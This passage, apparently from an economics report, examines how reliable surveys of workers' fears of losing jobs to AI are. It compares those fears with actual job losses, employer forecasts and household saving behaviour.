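Chance is a good explanation for the jump in worry among doctorate holders, from 0 to 14 percent. The Boston Fed hasn't published how many there were, but its percentages are consistent with a group of 22. In the 2024 wave, Bracha and Tang report that 5 percent of respondents with doctorates expected AI to harm their finances within a year and about 9 percent within five. Those figures would match one and two people out of 22, and the 14 percent a year later would match three. Twice as many people in each case would fit equally well, and survey weighting makes these estimates less certain. If there were 22 in each wave, the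 95 percent range around 14 percent runs from 3 to 35, and a difference at least as large as none against three would turn up 23 percent of the time even if doctorate holders' worry hadn't changed.

The worried workers number only 116 over the two years. Chapleau and colleagues divide them by age, by whether they use AI at work and by year into eight groups, which average fewer than 15 people each, and they warn that several of the groups are small.

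Publishing the number of people behind each percentage would cost nothing and would let readers judge how reliable it is. The alternatives are to merge doctorates with professional degrees, combine December surveys from several years, or pay for extra interviews. With 200 doctorate holders, the margin of error on the 14 percent figure would fall to about 5 percentage points.

### Guesses, careless answers and survey regulars

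In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argue that many people who answer 50 when asked for a probability mean that they have no idea, not that the chance is even. If one worker in ten typed 50 for that reason, and would on reflection have said 10, the average would be 4 points too high, a fifth of Hartley and colleagues' 20 percent. The Health and Retirement Study, an American panel of older people, has followed up some answers of 50 by asking whether the respondent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely or is just unsure. An AI survey could add the same follow-up question.

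Careless answers distort estimates of rare events more than estimates of common ones, because people whose true risk is near zero can hardly guess too low. Suppose one respondent in ten picks a number at random, averaging 50 percent. If everyone else puts their chance of losing their job for any reason at 15 percent, the overall average is 18.5 percent. If everyone else puts their chance of losing it to AI at 2 percent, the average is 6.8 percent, more than three times too high. Careless answers alone would therefore produce much of the pattern that the psychologists attribute to naming a cause.

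Hartley and colleagues screen for careless answers, but mostly too late in the questionnaire to help here. An item that tells people to choose purple and a check that age and birth year agree both come near the end. People who don't use generative AI at work leave long before that, just after giving their chance of losing their job. As a result, most of the workers who pull the overall average for that question down from 25 to 20 percent never had their attention tested. Moving the attention check to the start would fix this.

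An opt-in sample like this one may also not closely resemble the workforce. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center compared online samples with benchmarks from high-quality official sources. Opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for probability-based panels.

Hartley and colleagues' survey puts the share of workers using generative AI on the job in the mid-to-high 30s for late 2025, close to the 39 percent using AI tools that November in the New York Fed's panel, which was recruited from random addresses. The two surveys differ more by income. In the New York Fed's panel, use ranged from 15.9 percent of workers earning under $50,000 to 66.3 percent of those earning over $200,000, while in Hartley and colleagues' survey it ranged from about 20 percent to nearly 50 percent.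 Random answers would narrow the gap between income groups like this, although the surveys also measure income and time periods differently. Some of the results by industry and occupation in Hartley and colleagues' survey also look doubtful. Construction is among the industries where more than 40 percent use generative AI at work, yet construction workers were the least likely in the Philadelphia Fed's survey to think AI was affecting their own jobs. Electricians are among the occupations that most often use AI for programming, but the sample included ten of them.

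One bias of the New York Fed's panel is that it over-represents people who take surveys. When the Boston Fed's module asked about side jobs, 65 percent of respondents said they were currently completing surveys for pay. In a sense all of them were, since they were answering a paid survey, so the figure also shows how loosely people read questions. The panel's weights match American household heads on age, income, education and region, but don't adjust for interest in surveys or time spent online.

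Limiting the sample to household heads leaves out many young workers who live with their parents. This probably has little effect on the estimate for any single year. If the missing people made up a tenth of the workforce and worried twice as often as everyone else, including them would raise an estimate of 10 percent worried to 11 percent. The effect on the trend may be larger. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026, compared with 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and 3 among those aged 50 to 64. A sample with too few people under 30 will tend to understate how fast opinion is changing.

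Repeated interviewing also changes people's expectations. In *Learning-Through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (2023), Gwangmin Kim and Carola Binder found that members of the New York Fed's panel expected lower inflation, and were less uncertain about it, after taking the survey several times. Most of this effect should cancel out when researchers compare one December with another, because each wave has a similar mix of new and repeat respondents.

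Most of the people who answered the Boston Fed's module in December 2025 had answered the New York Fed's AI questions a month earlier, including one on whether AI would raise unemployment. The December 2024 respondents had not been asked such questions the month before. Some of the rise in the share of worried workers, from 5 to 10 percent, could come from that reminder, though its effect would have to be strong to last a month. Members who joined in November 2025 answered the Boston Fed's module but not the New York Fed's questions, so they could serve as a comparison group. That group would include only about 60 workers, perhaps six of them worried, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

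### Checking workers against their employers

If workers' answers about AI reflect what is happening where they work, those answers should agree with what employers report. Bracha and Tang tested this with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. The businesses are divided into six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year. For each industry, Bracha and Tang compared the share of firms planning to use more AI in the next six months with three answers from the workers in the December 2024 module.

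| Share of an industry's workers who | Correlation with firms' plans | p-value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to make them more productive | 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| Have had some AI training | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.36 to 0.88 |
| Worry about losing their job to AI | 0.37 | 0.18 | −0.18 to 0.74 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the two things were unrelated. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals. They are based on the number of industries implied by the p-values, which is about 15 for productivity and worry and about eight for training.

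The productivity result supports the survey, because firms and workers answered separately and still largely agreed on where AI was being introduced. This agreement doesn't show that workers will become more productive, since a tool that everyone expects to help may turn out not to.

The result for worry is weaker support but not a refutation. The plausible range includes both no correlation and one as strong as 0.7. It overlaps with the range for productivity, so the data can't establish that worry follows firms' plans less closely than hopes of productivity do. The estimates are noisy because the sample averages about 45 workers per industry, and with 5 percent worried, that is only about two worried people in each.

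Firms' plans to use AI are also a doubtful benchmark for workers' fear of dismissal. An accounting firm may adopt AI so that the same staff can take on more clients, and its accountants would then be right not to worry. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found such adoption common in the New York Fed's region, where more than 60 percent of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier. If adoption and worry were strongly correlated, workers might be reacting to the arrival of AI rather than to any plan to cut jobs.

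Bracha and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer questions to firms, which the Boston Fed's *Appendix to Current Policy Perspectives 26-8* identifies as the Census survey's 2025–2026 AI Supplement. Where more firms reported that AI had performed tasks their employees used to do, more workers expected AI to take on employees' tasks. Where more firms reported that AI had supplemented their employees' work, more workers reported gains in productivity. Both relationships were statistically significant. The first is closer to the question of replacement than the 2024 comparison was, but workers can lose some tasks without losing their jobs. Neither comparison tests the statement about worry.

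Part of the problem is the business data. Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that federal surveys often ask firms only yes-or-no questions about AI, ask them inconsistently, and don't link the answers to what happens to the firms' workers. In firms in the New York Fed's region, a small share of workers does most of the AI use, so few employees may have any contact with AI even in an industry where half the firms answer yes. The share of firms answering yes also gives a five-person estate agency as much weight as a bank with thousands of clerks.

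A better test would be to ask firms how many jobs they expect AI to remove over the next year, weight the answers by each firm's number of employees, and ask workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job to AI over the same 12 months. Even then, industry averages could agree when the insurance clerks who are worried work at one company and the planned cuts are at another. Only a survey of employers and their own staff could detect this.

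## Whether expected job losses come true

Researchers can also test workers' answers by checking who later loses their job. Economists have done this for decades with questions about job loss for any reason, but nobody has yet done it with questions about AI.

### Wrong on average but still informative

Suppose 1,000 workers estimate their chance of losing their job within a year, and researchers count the losses a year later. The workers' forecasts can succeed in two separate ways. The average estimate may match the share of workers who lost their jobs. Or workers who gave higher estimates may have lost their jobs more often than those who gave lower ones, even if the average is wrong.

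| Answer | Workers | Losses they expected | Losses that happened | Realized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 5 | 1% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 12 | 4% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 185 | 37 | 3.7% |

These workers expected 185 job losses and suffered 37, so their average answer was five times the actual rate. But those who answered 50 percent lost their jobs ten times as often as those who answered 5 percent. An official who used the answers to budget for unemployment benefits would set aside far too much money, though the answers would be very useful for identifying which workers were at risk.

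If 18.5 percent of every group had lost their jobs, the average answer would have been exactly right, but the answers would not have helped identify who was at risk.

Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022) point out in *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search* that researchers need forecasts and outcomes for the same people, risk and period to measure bias properly. Comparing one sample's forecasts with another sample's layoffs can show only whether the average forecast is roughly right and whether it moves in the right direction.

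### What happened to Australian workers

*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), by economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia, uses 2001 to 2019 data from a survey of more than 17,000 Australians who are interviewed every year. Interviewers ask employed people for the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. A year later, they ask the same people whether an employer has fired them or made them redundant since.

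The forecast question counts a contract that isn't renewed as a job loss, but the later question mentions only being "fired or made redundant". A university tutor who correctly predicts that her contract will lapse might therefore answer no a year later, and her forecast would look wrong.

Workers overestimated their risk at every level of stated risk, and the gap was wider for those who stated a higher risk, as in the invented table. This may be because people who expect dismissal resign first. But the economists found that expected job loss was still higher than the rate at which people left jobs for any reason, including resignation. Those departures should also include lapsed contracts, so the mismatch in wording probably can't explain the whole gap.

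Workers who gave themselves a higher chance of losing their job did lose it more often. Across nearly 115,000 observations, each extra percentage point of stated risk went with an extra 0.18 points of actual risk. After controlling for factors such as age, education, industry and time in the job, the increase was between 0.09 and 0.17 points, depending on the method. So a worker who answers 60 percent is between 4.5 and 9 points more likely to lose her job than one who answers 10 percent. If the answers were accurate, the difference would be 50 points.

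*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* also reports that stated risk alone explains only 3 percent of the variation in who lost their job. Even excellent forecasts would explain little of it, because job loss is rare and partly a matter of luck. In the invented table, the answers sort workers perfectly into groups with risks of 1, 4 and 10 percent, but would still explain only about 3 percent of the variation.

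The link between stated risk and job loss was nearly as strong (0.15 instead of 0.17) when the economists compared workers' answers with their own answers in other years, so it does not arise simply because some people are both anxious and in unstable work. Among people who lost a job, stated risk had been rising for two years beforehand and returned to its earlier level within a year of the loss. Many of them had evidently noticed something that the survey didn't record, perhaps a lost client or a new owner.

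The economists offer some tentative reasons for the overestimate. People tend to exaggerate small probabilities in general. Some workers also seem to be pessimists, since those who overestimated their chance of losing a job were slightly more likely to underestimate their chance of finding one when unemployed. A worker who fears dismissal may also work harder and so keep the job. For example, a copywriter who fears losing her job to AI could learn to use the software because of that fear, and keep her job as a result.

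People who have already lost their jobs are usually too optimistic about finding another. On average, unemployed Australians overestimated their chance of finding a suitable job within a year, although those who gave themselves very little chance were too pessimistic. Mueller and Spinnewijn describe similar over-optimism among job seekers elsewhere. So workers may overestimate their chance of losing a job but underestimate how long they would be out of work.

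### Americans, and what counts as losing a job

The best-known American test is Melvin Stephens's *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (2003), which used a panel of older Americans. It found that the risk of job loss people reported predicted who later lost a job, even after controlling for demographic traits known to affect job loss. People who saw a higher risk also expected larger falls in earnings.

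Older workers may be unusually good at predicting job losses because they have more experience with their employers. A 58-year-old machinist who has seen three rounds of layoffs at the same plant probably has a better idea of who will be laid off next than a graduate in her first job. The result may therefore not hold for younger workers.

*Job Finding, Job Loss and Consumption Behaviour* (Koc, 2015) used a monthly online panel of 2,398 Americans between 2009 and 2013. Because many members dropped out before the period their forecasts covered had ended, Koc converted each answer into a monthly risk and compared it with what happened the following month. The answers implied an average monthly risk of 3 percent, but only 0.78 percent of employed people became unemployed. When he sorted the answers into six groups, the groups that gave higher answers lost their jobs more often, but the increase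 was much smaller than the answers implied.

Part of that fourfold gap may come from how Koc converts workers' answers into monthly rates. The question he quotes asks about the next 12 months, but he describes employed people as forecasting six months ahead when he converts their answers. An answer of 15 percent, about the average in his sample, is 2.7 percent a month over six months but only 1.3 percent over twelve. With the twelve-month horizon, workers' estimate of their risk would have been less than double the actual risk.

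How much Americans overestimate their risk also depends on what counts as losing a job. In 2024, workers in the New York Fed's panel put their chance of losing their job within a year at 13 percent on average, according to Hartley and colleagues. The actual rate of job loss is lower or higher than that, depending on the source.

| Source of the realized rate | What it counts | Rate over a year |
|---|---|---|
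| Koc's panel, 2009–2013 | Employed one month, looking for work the next | About 9% |
| Current Population Survey | Employed one month, unemployed the next | About 12% |
| Survey of Income and Program Participation, a government panel | Job loss within a year | 16% |

The first two figures are monthly rates of 0.78 and 1.1 percent, converted on the assumption that everyone faces the same risk. If a firm lays off a designer on Friday and she starts a new job on Monday, she has lost a job but never appears in the monthly counts. The counts also include some people who quit without another job to go to. It is therefore unclear whether American workers overestimate the total. The Australian evidence, which follows the same people for a full year, suggests that workers there do.

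The New York Fed returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which looks at how workers' perceptions and expectations differ from aggregate labour market statistics. Some of these differences could come from what the statistics count rather than from forecasting errors.

### Slow to notice a downturn

Even if workers overestimate or underestimate their risk of losing a job, changes in their answers could still warn of layoffs. *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the New York Fed panel's answers since 2013 with job losses in the Current Population Survey three months later. The two surveys question different people, so the comparison tests whether workers are right on average, not whether individuals predict their own job losses. The correlation was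 0.51, and would have been higher without the pandemic. In early 2020 expected job losses jumped, but actual losses jumped far more. Within two months the two series were moving together again.

Workers could not be expected to foresee a pandemic, so Du and colleagues also built a fairer benchmark from data available at the time. For each month, they used a statistical method to pick, from about 600 data series, the ones that had best predicted job flows over the previous ten years, and used those to forecast job flows over the next three months. Workers' average answers responded less to changing conditions than these forecasts did.

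Du and colleagues give two explanations. Workers may be slow to take in news about the economy, or the risk may be rising for only some of them. If a slump threatens only builders, nurses have no reason to change their answers, so the average will barely move even though nobody is mistaken.

Most of the recessions in this research happened before the panel began, so the evidence on them relies on estimates of workers' fears. Du and colleagues estimated those fears back to 1978 from workers' answers to other questions in the University of Michigan's survey. They also decline to say whether workers are too pessimistic on average, because the result depends on how researchers combine individual answers.

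Australian workers made the opposite error. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* reports that their stated risk of job loss rose by more than their estimated risk in the 2001 downturn and again during the global financial crisis. Australia avoided a recession in that crisis, so many of the feared layoffs never came, while the United States had a severe recession. Workers in both countries may react to alarming news in much the same way, which would look like too little worry in the United States and too much in Australia.

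That makes it hard to say whether fears about AI are likely to be too strong or too weak. The American record suggests that if AI caused a wave of layoffs, workers' estimates would lag behind it. Du and colleagues conclude that the least educated workers are the slowest to revise their beliefs overall, but errors about job loss lasted longest among graduates. About 55 percent of an error in graduates' forecasts carried over to the next three months, compared with 20 percent among people with a high school education or less. Graduates also do more of the work that AI can speed up.

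### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Hartley and colleagues argue that workers' fears about AI go well beyond what has happened so far. They base this on data about occupations, not on the workers they surveyed.

They use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 1.0 percent of paralegals and 1.5 percent of roofers moved from work into unemployment each month, and that afterwards the figures were 1.2 and 1.6 percent. AI can do little of a roofer's work, so the roofers' rise of 0.1 percentage points is an estimate of how much the paralegals' risk would have risen without AI. The paralegals' risk rose by 0.2 points, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 0.1 points. The method works only if the risk would have changed by the same amount in both occupations without AI.

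The economists compared 85 occupational groups rather than two, using exposure scores that estimate how much of each group's work a language model could do in half the time without loss of quality. They looked at online job postings from February 2021 to February 2025, and at moves out of work from February 2021 to November 2025 in the Current Population Survey, which questions the same people in consecutive months and so shows who has stopped working.

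Exposure scores are abstract, so the economists expressed the results in terms of AI use. They predicted each group's AI use from its exposure score, then estimated what happens when predicted use is 10 percentage points higher. They didn't rely on actual use because a struggling firm might both push its staff to use AI and lay some of them off, which would make AI look responsible for the layoffs.

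| Outcome | Estimated effect of 10 more points of predicted use | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | −8% to +3% |
| Monthly moves from work to unemployment | +0.14 points | −0.10 to +0.37 points |
| Monthly moves from work to not looking for a job | +0.03 points | −0.11 to +0.17 points |

All three ranges include zero, so the economists found no statistically significant effect. The results were similar when they changed which small occupations they left out, and when they compared only the most and least exposed quarters of occupations. Hartley and colleagues say they can rule out anything close to the large-scale displacement people fear.

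The estimates are compatible with no effect, but also with one that workers would notice. About 1.1 percent of workers move from work to unemployment in a typical month, so an increase of 0.37 points would raise the risk by a third. Over a year, roughly 16 workers in 100 would become unemployed instead of 12.

Workers' answers also imply only a modest difference between occupations in the risk of job loss. Workers in the more exposed half reported a 21 percent risk over 24 months, and those in the other half reported 16 percent. Spread evenly, these come to 0.98 and 0.72 percent a month, a gap of about 0.25 points. If the two halves differ by at least about seven points in predicted AI use, a gap of that size lies within the range that Hartley and colleagues couldn't rule out. Their test found no sign that exposed workers are losing more jobs, but it couldn't have detected a gap as small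 as the one workers expect.

A comparison between occupations also cannot detect losses that hit all of them equally. If a retailer cuts warehouse staff to pay for software that its accountants will use, the losses fall on an occupation with low exposure, and this makes AI's estimated effect smaller.

One version of the test did find a significant effect. When Hartley and colleagues used an exposure score from Anthropic, based largely on how people use AI in practice, job postings fell by 11 percent for every 10 points of predicted use. Moves into unemployment still showed no significant change. They distrust this result because firms that need to cut labour costs may be the ones adopting AI fastest. This is reasonable, but a measure based on actual use may also better identify the jobs that AI is changing. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

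### Jobs that young people never get

Some other researchers have found losses, mostly among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer.

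These findings are consistent with the null result. If people under 26 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a 19 percent fall in their employment lowers the total by only about 1.5 percent. And when a law firm takes on three trainees instead of ten, the reduction doesn't show up in layoffs or in moves from work to unemployment.

Expectation surveys could also miss this kind of loss. The seven trainees whom the firm didn't hire had no jobs there to lose, and the firm's existing lawyers could truthfully report a low risk of losing theirs. If AI mostly reduces hiring, workers' forecasts of losing their jobs could turn out far too high even if AI seriously harmed employment.

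### What employers expect

Employers know more than their staff about planned cuts, so their forecasts are a useful comparison. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Employees, whom the researchers surveyed separately, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

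The 0.7 percent reduction that executives forecast would be seven jobs in a company of 1,000 people. American workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey put the chance of losing a job to AI within two years much higher, at one in five. The two figures measure different things, because the executives forecast net employment. A bank that dismissed 50 clerks and hired 43 engineers would report a reduction of seven. But if a fifth of a company's staff lost their jobs to AI while total employment fell by less than 1 percent, the company would have to replace almost everyone it dismissed.

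Employers' forecasts could also be wrong. Executives know their budgets, but they have little basis for predicting what AI will be able to do in three years, and some may understate planned cuts even in a confidential survey.

*Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk* (Lehner, Talesara and Wickard, 2025) used Austrian surveys linked to official records and found that some firms have persistently higher layoff rates than others. Unemployed workers preferred the safer firms and believed that past layoffs predict future ones, but were often wrong about which firms were safer. Someone already employed by a firm probably knows more about its layoff risk. Still, if workers struggle to identify firms with a long record of layoffs, they will probably find it harder to predict which will replace staff with AI, because there is hardly any record of that.

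### Forecasts that nobody has checked

No published study has tested whether the people who fear losing their job to AI are the ones who later lose it. Hartley and colleagues survey each person only once, so they can't see who later loses a job. Their data on job losses also end in November 2025, four months before they first asked workers who don't use AI the question about it. When they say workers' fears "are not borne out", they are comparing forecasts about the next two years with events that had already happened. They acknowledge they can't say whether workers are foreseeing displacement or misreading their own experience.

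The New York Fed's panel could provide a first check on whether workers who worry about AI are more likely to lose their jobs. Everyone who answered the Boston Fed's module in December 2025 has since left the panel, and until they left, the survey recorded each month whether they were still working. But only about 70 of those workers were worried about AI, and they had an average of about five months left on the panel. If they became unemployed at the usual rate of 1.1 percent a month, about four would have done so. If their risk were double that, the number would be about eight, but chance alone would produce a result that high about one time in twenty. With so few people, only a very strong link would show up reliably.

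The two-year forecasts that workers gave in March 2026 cannot be checked until March 2028. The first forecasts by generative AI users, made in early 2025, can be checked in early 2027. Even then, Hartley and colleagues would need to find out what happened to the people who answered.

Official statistics will give a rough answer about the average sooner. If 20 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI over two years at a steady pace, about 0.9 percent will do so each month, close to the 1.1 percent who now move from work to unemployment each month for any reason. If these losses came on top of the usual ones and most of these workers became unemployed, the monthly rate would almost double, and the increase would be easy to see. A much smaller rise would mean that workers had overestimated AI's threat, unless most of those who lost their jobs quickly found others or stopped looking for work.

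To find out whether the workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were the ones who lost them, researchers need a survey that follows the same people past the end of the forecast period. Germany's Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people every year and already asks about losing a job within two years. If it added a question about AI, researchers could compare later job losses among people who rated the risk high and people who rated it low. They should start by counting losses for any reason, since many workers who lose a job will never know how much AI had to do with it.

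## Whether worried households behave differently

Fear of losing a job can change what a household does with its money, even if the job turns out to be safe. For decades, economists have compared how likely people think they are to lose their job for any reason with what their households later spend. Most have found that fear makes people cut back a little. The evidence on AI is newer and more limited, and it seems to point the other way, since workers who worry about AI are more likely than others to expect to save less.

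### Saving for a loss that may never come

Suppose a paralegal takes home $48,000 a year and has no savings, no partner and no right to unemployment benefits. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that next year she will lose her job and go six months without pay, which would cost her $24,000. Her expected loss is $2,400.

If she were certain to lose $2,400 next year, she could spread the loss evenly by saving $1,200 now and spending $46,800 in both years. But she will lose either nothing or half her income, and $1,200 would hardly help in the bad year. An extra $100 is worth much more to her in that year, when it goes towards the rent, than in a good year, when it buys a nicer holiday. So she has a reason to save more than $1,200, and anything she saves above that is precautionary saving.

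The extra amount depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a person when she is poor. Du and colleagues' business cycle model makes the common assumption that halving a person's spending makes the next dollar worth four times as much to her.

| Chance of six months without pay | Expected loss | Saving if that loss were certain | Saving against the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,400 | $1,200 | About $2,800 |
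| 20% | $4,800 | $2,400 | About $4,650 |

On that assumption, more than half of what she saves against the 10 percent risk is precautionary. If news about AI doubled her estimate of the risk to 20 percent, she would cut this year's spending by about another 4 percent.

Most real households would cut back less, because they have benefits, a second earner or many years over which to spread a loss. In the model, wealthy households change their spending little when the risk rises, because they already have a cushion. Households short of cash also change their spending little, because they can't cut much. A paralegal whose rent, food and loan payments come to $47,500 can't put aside $2,800, however frightened she is. So a worried household that isn't saving more may be unable to.

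### Cutting back while still employed

To test whether worry about losing a job reduces spending, researchers check whether a household's spending changes when its own reported risk of job loss does. Comparing worried and unworried people isn't enough, because people who are gloomy by temperament may always report a high risk and live frugally, which would make it look as if worry reduces spending.

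Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American panel survey. Among household heads who had a job two years in a row, he compared those who were out of work in the third year with those who weren't. In the second year, households whose head would be out of work a year later spent 2.7 percent less on food than expected from their earlier spending and the trend among other households. Their food spending fell by another 7 to 8 percent when unemployment came.

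Hendren measured changes in each household's spending, so someone who had always been frugal would not affect the result. The early cut in spending could still have another explanation, such as employers reducing people's hours before dismissing them. But these households' incomes had not fallen noticeably, and the estimate stayed at 2.7 percent when he allowed for changes in household income, so they seem to have expected the job losses.

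Families can also respond by earning more. Hendren studied married people in the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance that they will lose their job within a year. About 3.9 percent of all spouses started paid work between one interview and the next, two years later. The rate was about 2 percentage points higher for spouses of people who put their risk above 50 percent than for spouses of those who answered zero.

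The link between a worker's stated risk of job loss and a spouse's move into work was just as strong among workers who kept their jobs, so the spouses were responding to the risk and not to the loss itself. Hendren also found that the answer a worker had given two years earlier did not predict whether the spouse started working. If insecure workers tended to marry people who go in and out of work, the earlier answer should have predicted this about as well as the current one.

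*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* uses data on the stated worries and spending of the same Australian households, and compares each household with itself in other years. When the household head's stated chance of losing a job rose from 0 to 100 percent, total spending in the following year fell by 4 percent, even if the head kept the job. Spending on groceries and on meals out did not change significantly.

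The Australian effect looks much smaller than the American one. A 10-point rise in the risk of job loss that Australians report goes with a spending cut of only 0.4 percent. Hendren's American figures imply a cut in food spending of roughly 2.7 percent for the same rise. He estimates that people get about a tenth of the news about a coming job loss in the year when their food spending falls by 2.7 percent.

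The gap narrows once we allow for how much the Australian answers exaggerate the risk. A rise from 0 to 100 in the stated risk corresponded to a rise of only about 10 to 18 points in the actual risk. If households cut spending by 4 percent in response to that actual rise, they cut it by 2.2 to 4 percent for every 10 points, which is close to Hendren's figure. People may report a high risk in a survey but spend as if it were much smaller.

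This reconciliation is only rough, and it doesn't explain why Americans spent less on food while Australians didn't cut their grocery spending. The Australian comparison also adjusts for household size and year but not for income, so it would overstate the effect of worry if, for example, workers who lost overtime became both poorer and more worried.

*Expectations and Household Spending*, which uses monthly data from an American panel during and after the Great Recession, reports that the effect of unemployment risk on total spending is hard to detect, because rent, utilities and car payments are mostly fixed from month to month. Spending that people can adjust more easily did respond. A worried household may therefore cut back on things like weekends away long before its total spending changes noticeably.

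### Does it help to have seen it coming?

If worried households do save, a job loss should hurt them less. Liberty Street Economics' *Expecting the Unexpected* (2019), by Fatih Karahan, Brendan Moore and Laura Pilossoph, tested this with the New York Fed's panel. Households cut their spending by 3.5 percent on average when the head became unemployed, and by about 5 percent when the loss was unexpected. Households that had expected the loss also seemed to cut back, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

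The three economists counted a job loss as expected if the worker's stated risk had been well above the actual rate for people of similar background. Habitual pessimists would fall into that group even when a layoff surprised them. They would then cut their spending as sharply as other surprised workers, which probably makes the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

Dias da Silva, Rusinova and Weißler (2023), in *Consumption effects of job loss expectations*, found much the same in the euro area, where losing a job reduced spending less for workers who had expected it. By contrast, *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* found that the typical Australian household cut its total spending by 9 percent in the year of unemployment, and by similar amounts whether or not it had expected the job loss.

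The Australian result may be explained by many households seeing the loss coming but being unable to prepare for it. Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph suggest the same explanation for the Americans who expected to lose their job and still had to cut back. For example, a cleaner on a short contract may know exactly when her pay will stop but have nothing left each month to save.

### When many people worry at once

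Du and colleagues simulated total American consumer spending from 1988 to 2020 to estimate how much fear of unemployment reduces it. Their model used both the actual rates at which people lost and found jobs and the rates people expected.

In the simulation, spending at the low point of the Great Recession was 1.5 percent below normal, but it would have been 3 percent below if workers had judged their risks accurately. Because their fears rose too slowly, workers kept spending at first and had saved too little when the layoffs came. This made the initial fall smaller but the recovery slower, and most of the harm fell on the people who lost their jobs.

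Du and colleagues' simulation assumes that households act on the risks they report, so it doesn't test whether worried people save more or spend less. It shows how large the effect of fear would be if households behaved like the paralegal.

Almost all the precautionary saving in the simulation came from people's doubts about finding another job, because their estimates of the chance of losing one barely moved in recessions. Similarly, American workers in 2026 are only a little more afraid of dismissal than usual but have unusually low confidence about finding new work. Asking workers only whether AI will take their jobs could therefore miss the worry that restrains spending more. An illustrator may expect her employer to keep her on and still save heavily because she doubts that anyone else is hiring illustrators.

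Fears about AI could also prove unfounded. Du and colleagues modeled a case in which households expect layoffs to rise in ten months, but the rise never comes. Households spend less while they build up savings, then more than normal as they use the extra savings, so the fear only delays their spending. But the model leaves out the effects on other businesses in the meantime, such as a café that lays off waiters because its regulars stay away for ten months.

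### Worried about AI and expecting to save less

In its module, the Boston Fed asked workers in December 2024 and December 2025 whether they expected "to save a lower share of my earnings next year". The proportion who did rose from 11 to 21 percent, according to Chapleau and colleagues. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect this, after controlling for income, age, occupation and other differences. If worry led to precautionary saving, we might expect them to be less likely.

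Between 2024 and 2025, the share of workers who expected to save less rose by 10 points, and worry about AI explains almost none of that rise. The share of workers who were worried grew by about 5 points. If each additional worried worker became 8 points more likely to expect to save less, the overall share would rise by only 0.4 points. The share also rose by 10 points among workers who weren't worried.

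The gap between worried and unworried workers may also have shrunk. Worried workers were about 15 points more likely than unworried workers to expect lower saving in 2024, but only about 5 points more likely in 2025. The share of worried workers expecting lower saving was about the same in both years, while the share of unworried workers rose. The 2024 figure rests on only a few dozen worried people, though. Across both waves, which include 116 worried workers, the gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of probably around 7 points.

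A shortage of cash is the best-supported explanation. In 2025 the Boston Fed also asked workers whether they could have afforded the same goods and services they bought in 2024, and 41 percent said no. Of those, 35 percent expected to save a smaller share of their earnings, compared with 11 percent of the rest. In the full analysis, workers who could afford less but weren't worried about AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share than workers with neither problem. For workers with both problems, the difference was nearly twice as large.

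Among workers who were already short of money, worry about AI added about 12 points. Across all workers in 2025 it added about half that on average, so the effect must have been much smaller for those who could still afford their usual shopping. This fits the idea that fear can make a household save more only if it has money to spare. But a shortage of cash explains only why a worried worker doesn't save more, not why she expects to save less than a colleague who is just as short of money but isn't worried.

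In some cases, AI itself might be why people are both short of money and worried about AI. A freelance translator whose rates have dropped since her clients bought translation software would be one example. The affordability question can't identify such cases because it doesn't distinguish people hit by higher prices from people whose income has fallen.

General pessimism could also link the two answers. Chapleau and colleagues try to remove it by controlling for whether each respondent's saving rate had already fallen between 2023 and 2024. This helps with people who have had a run of bad luck or always expect the worst, but not with someone who recently became pessimistic about everything. The economists also can't compare the same worker across years, as the Australian study did, because the two waves questioned different people.

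The format may add to the problem, because both questions asked people whether they agreed with a gloomy statement, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement. The New York Fed's monthly questions offer a better control, because the same people also gave the percent chance that US unemployment would rise. If the 8-point gap remained among workers who were equally gloomy about the economy, pessimism would be a much weaker explanation.

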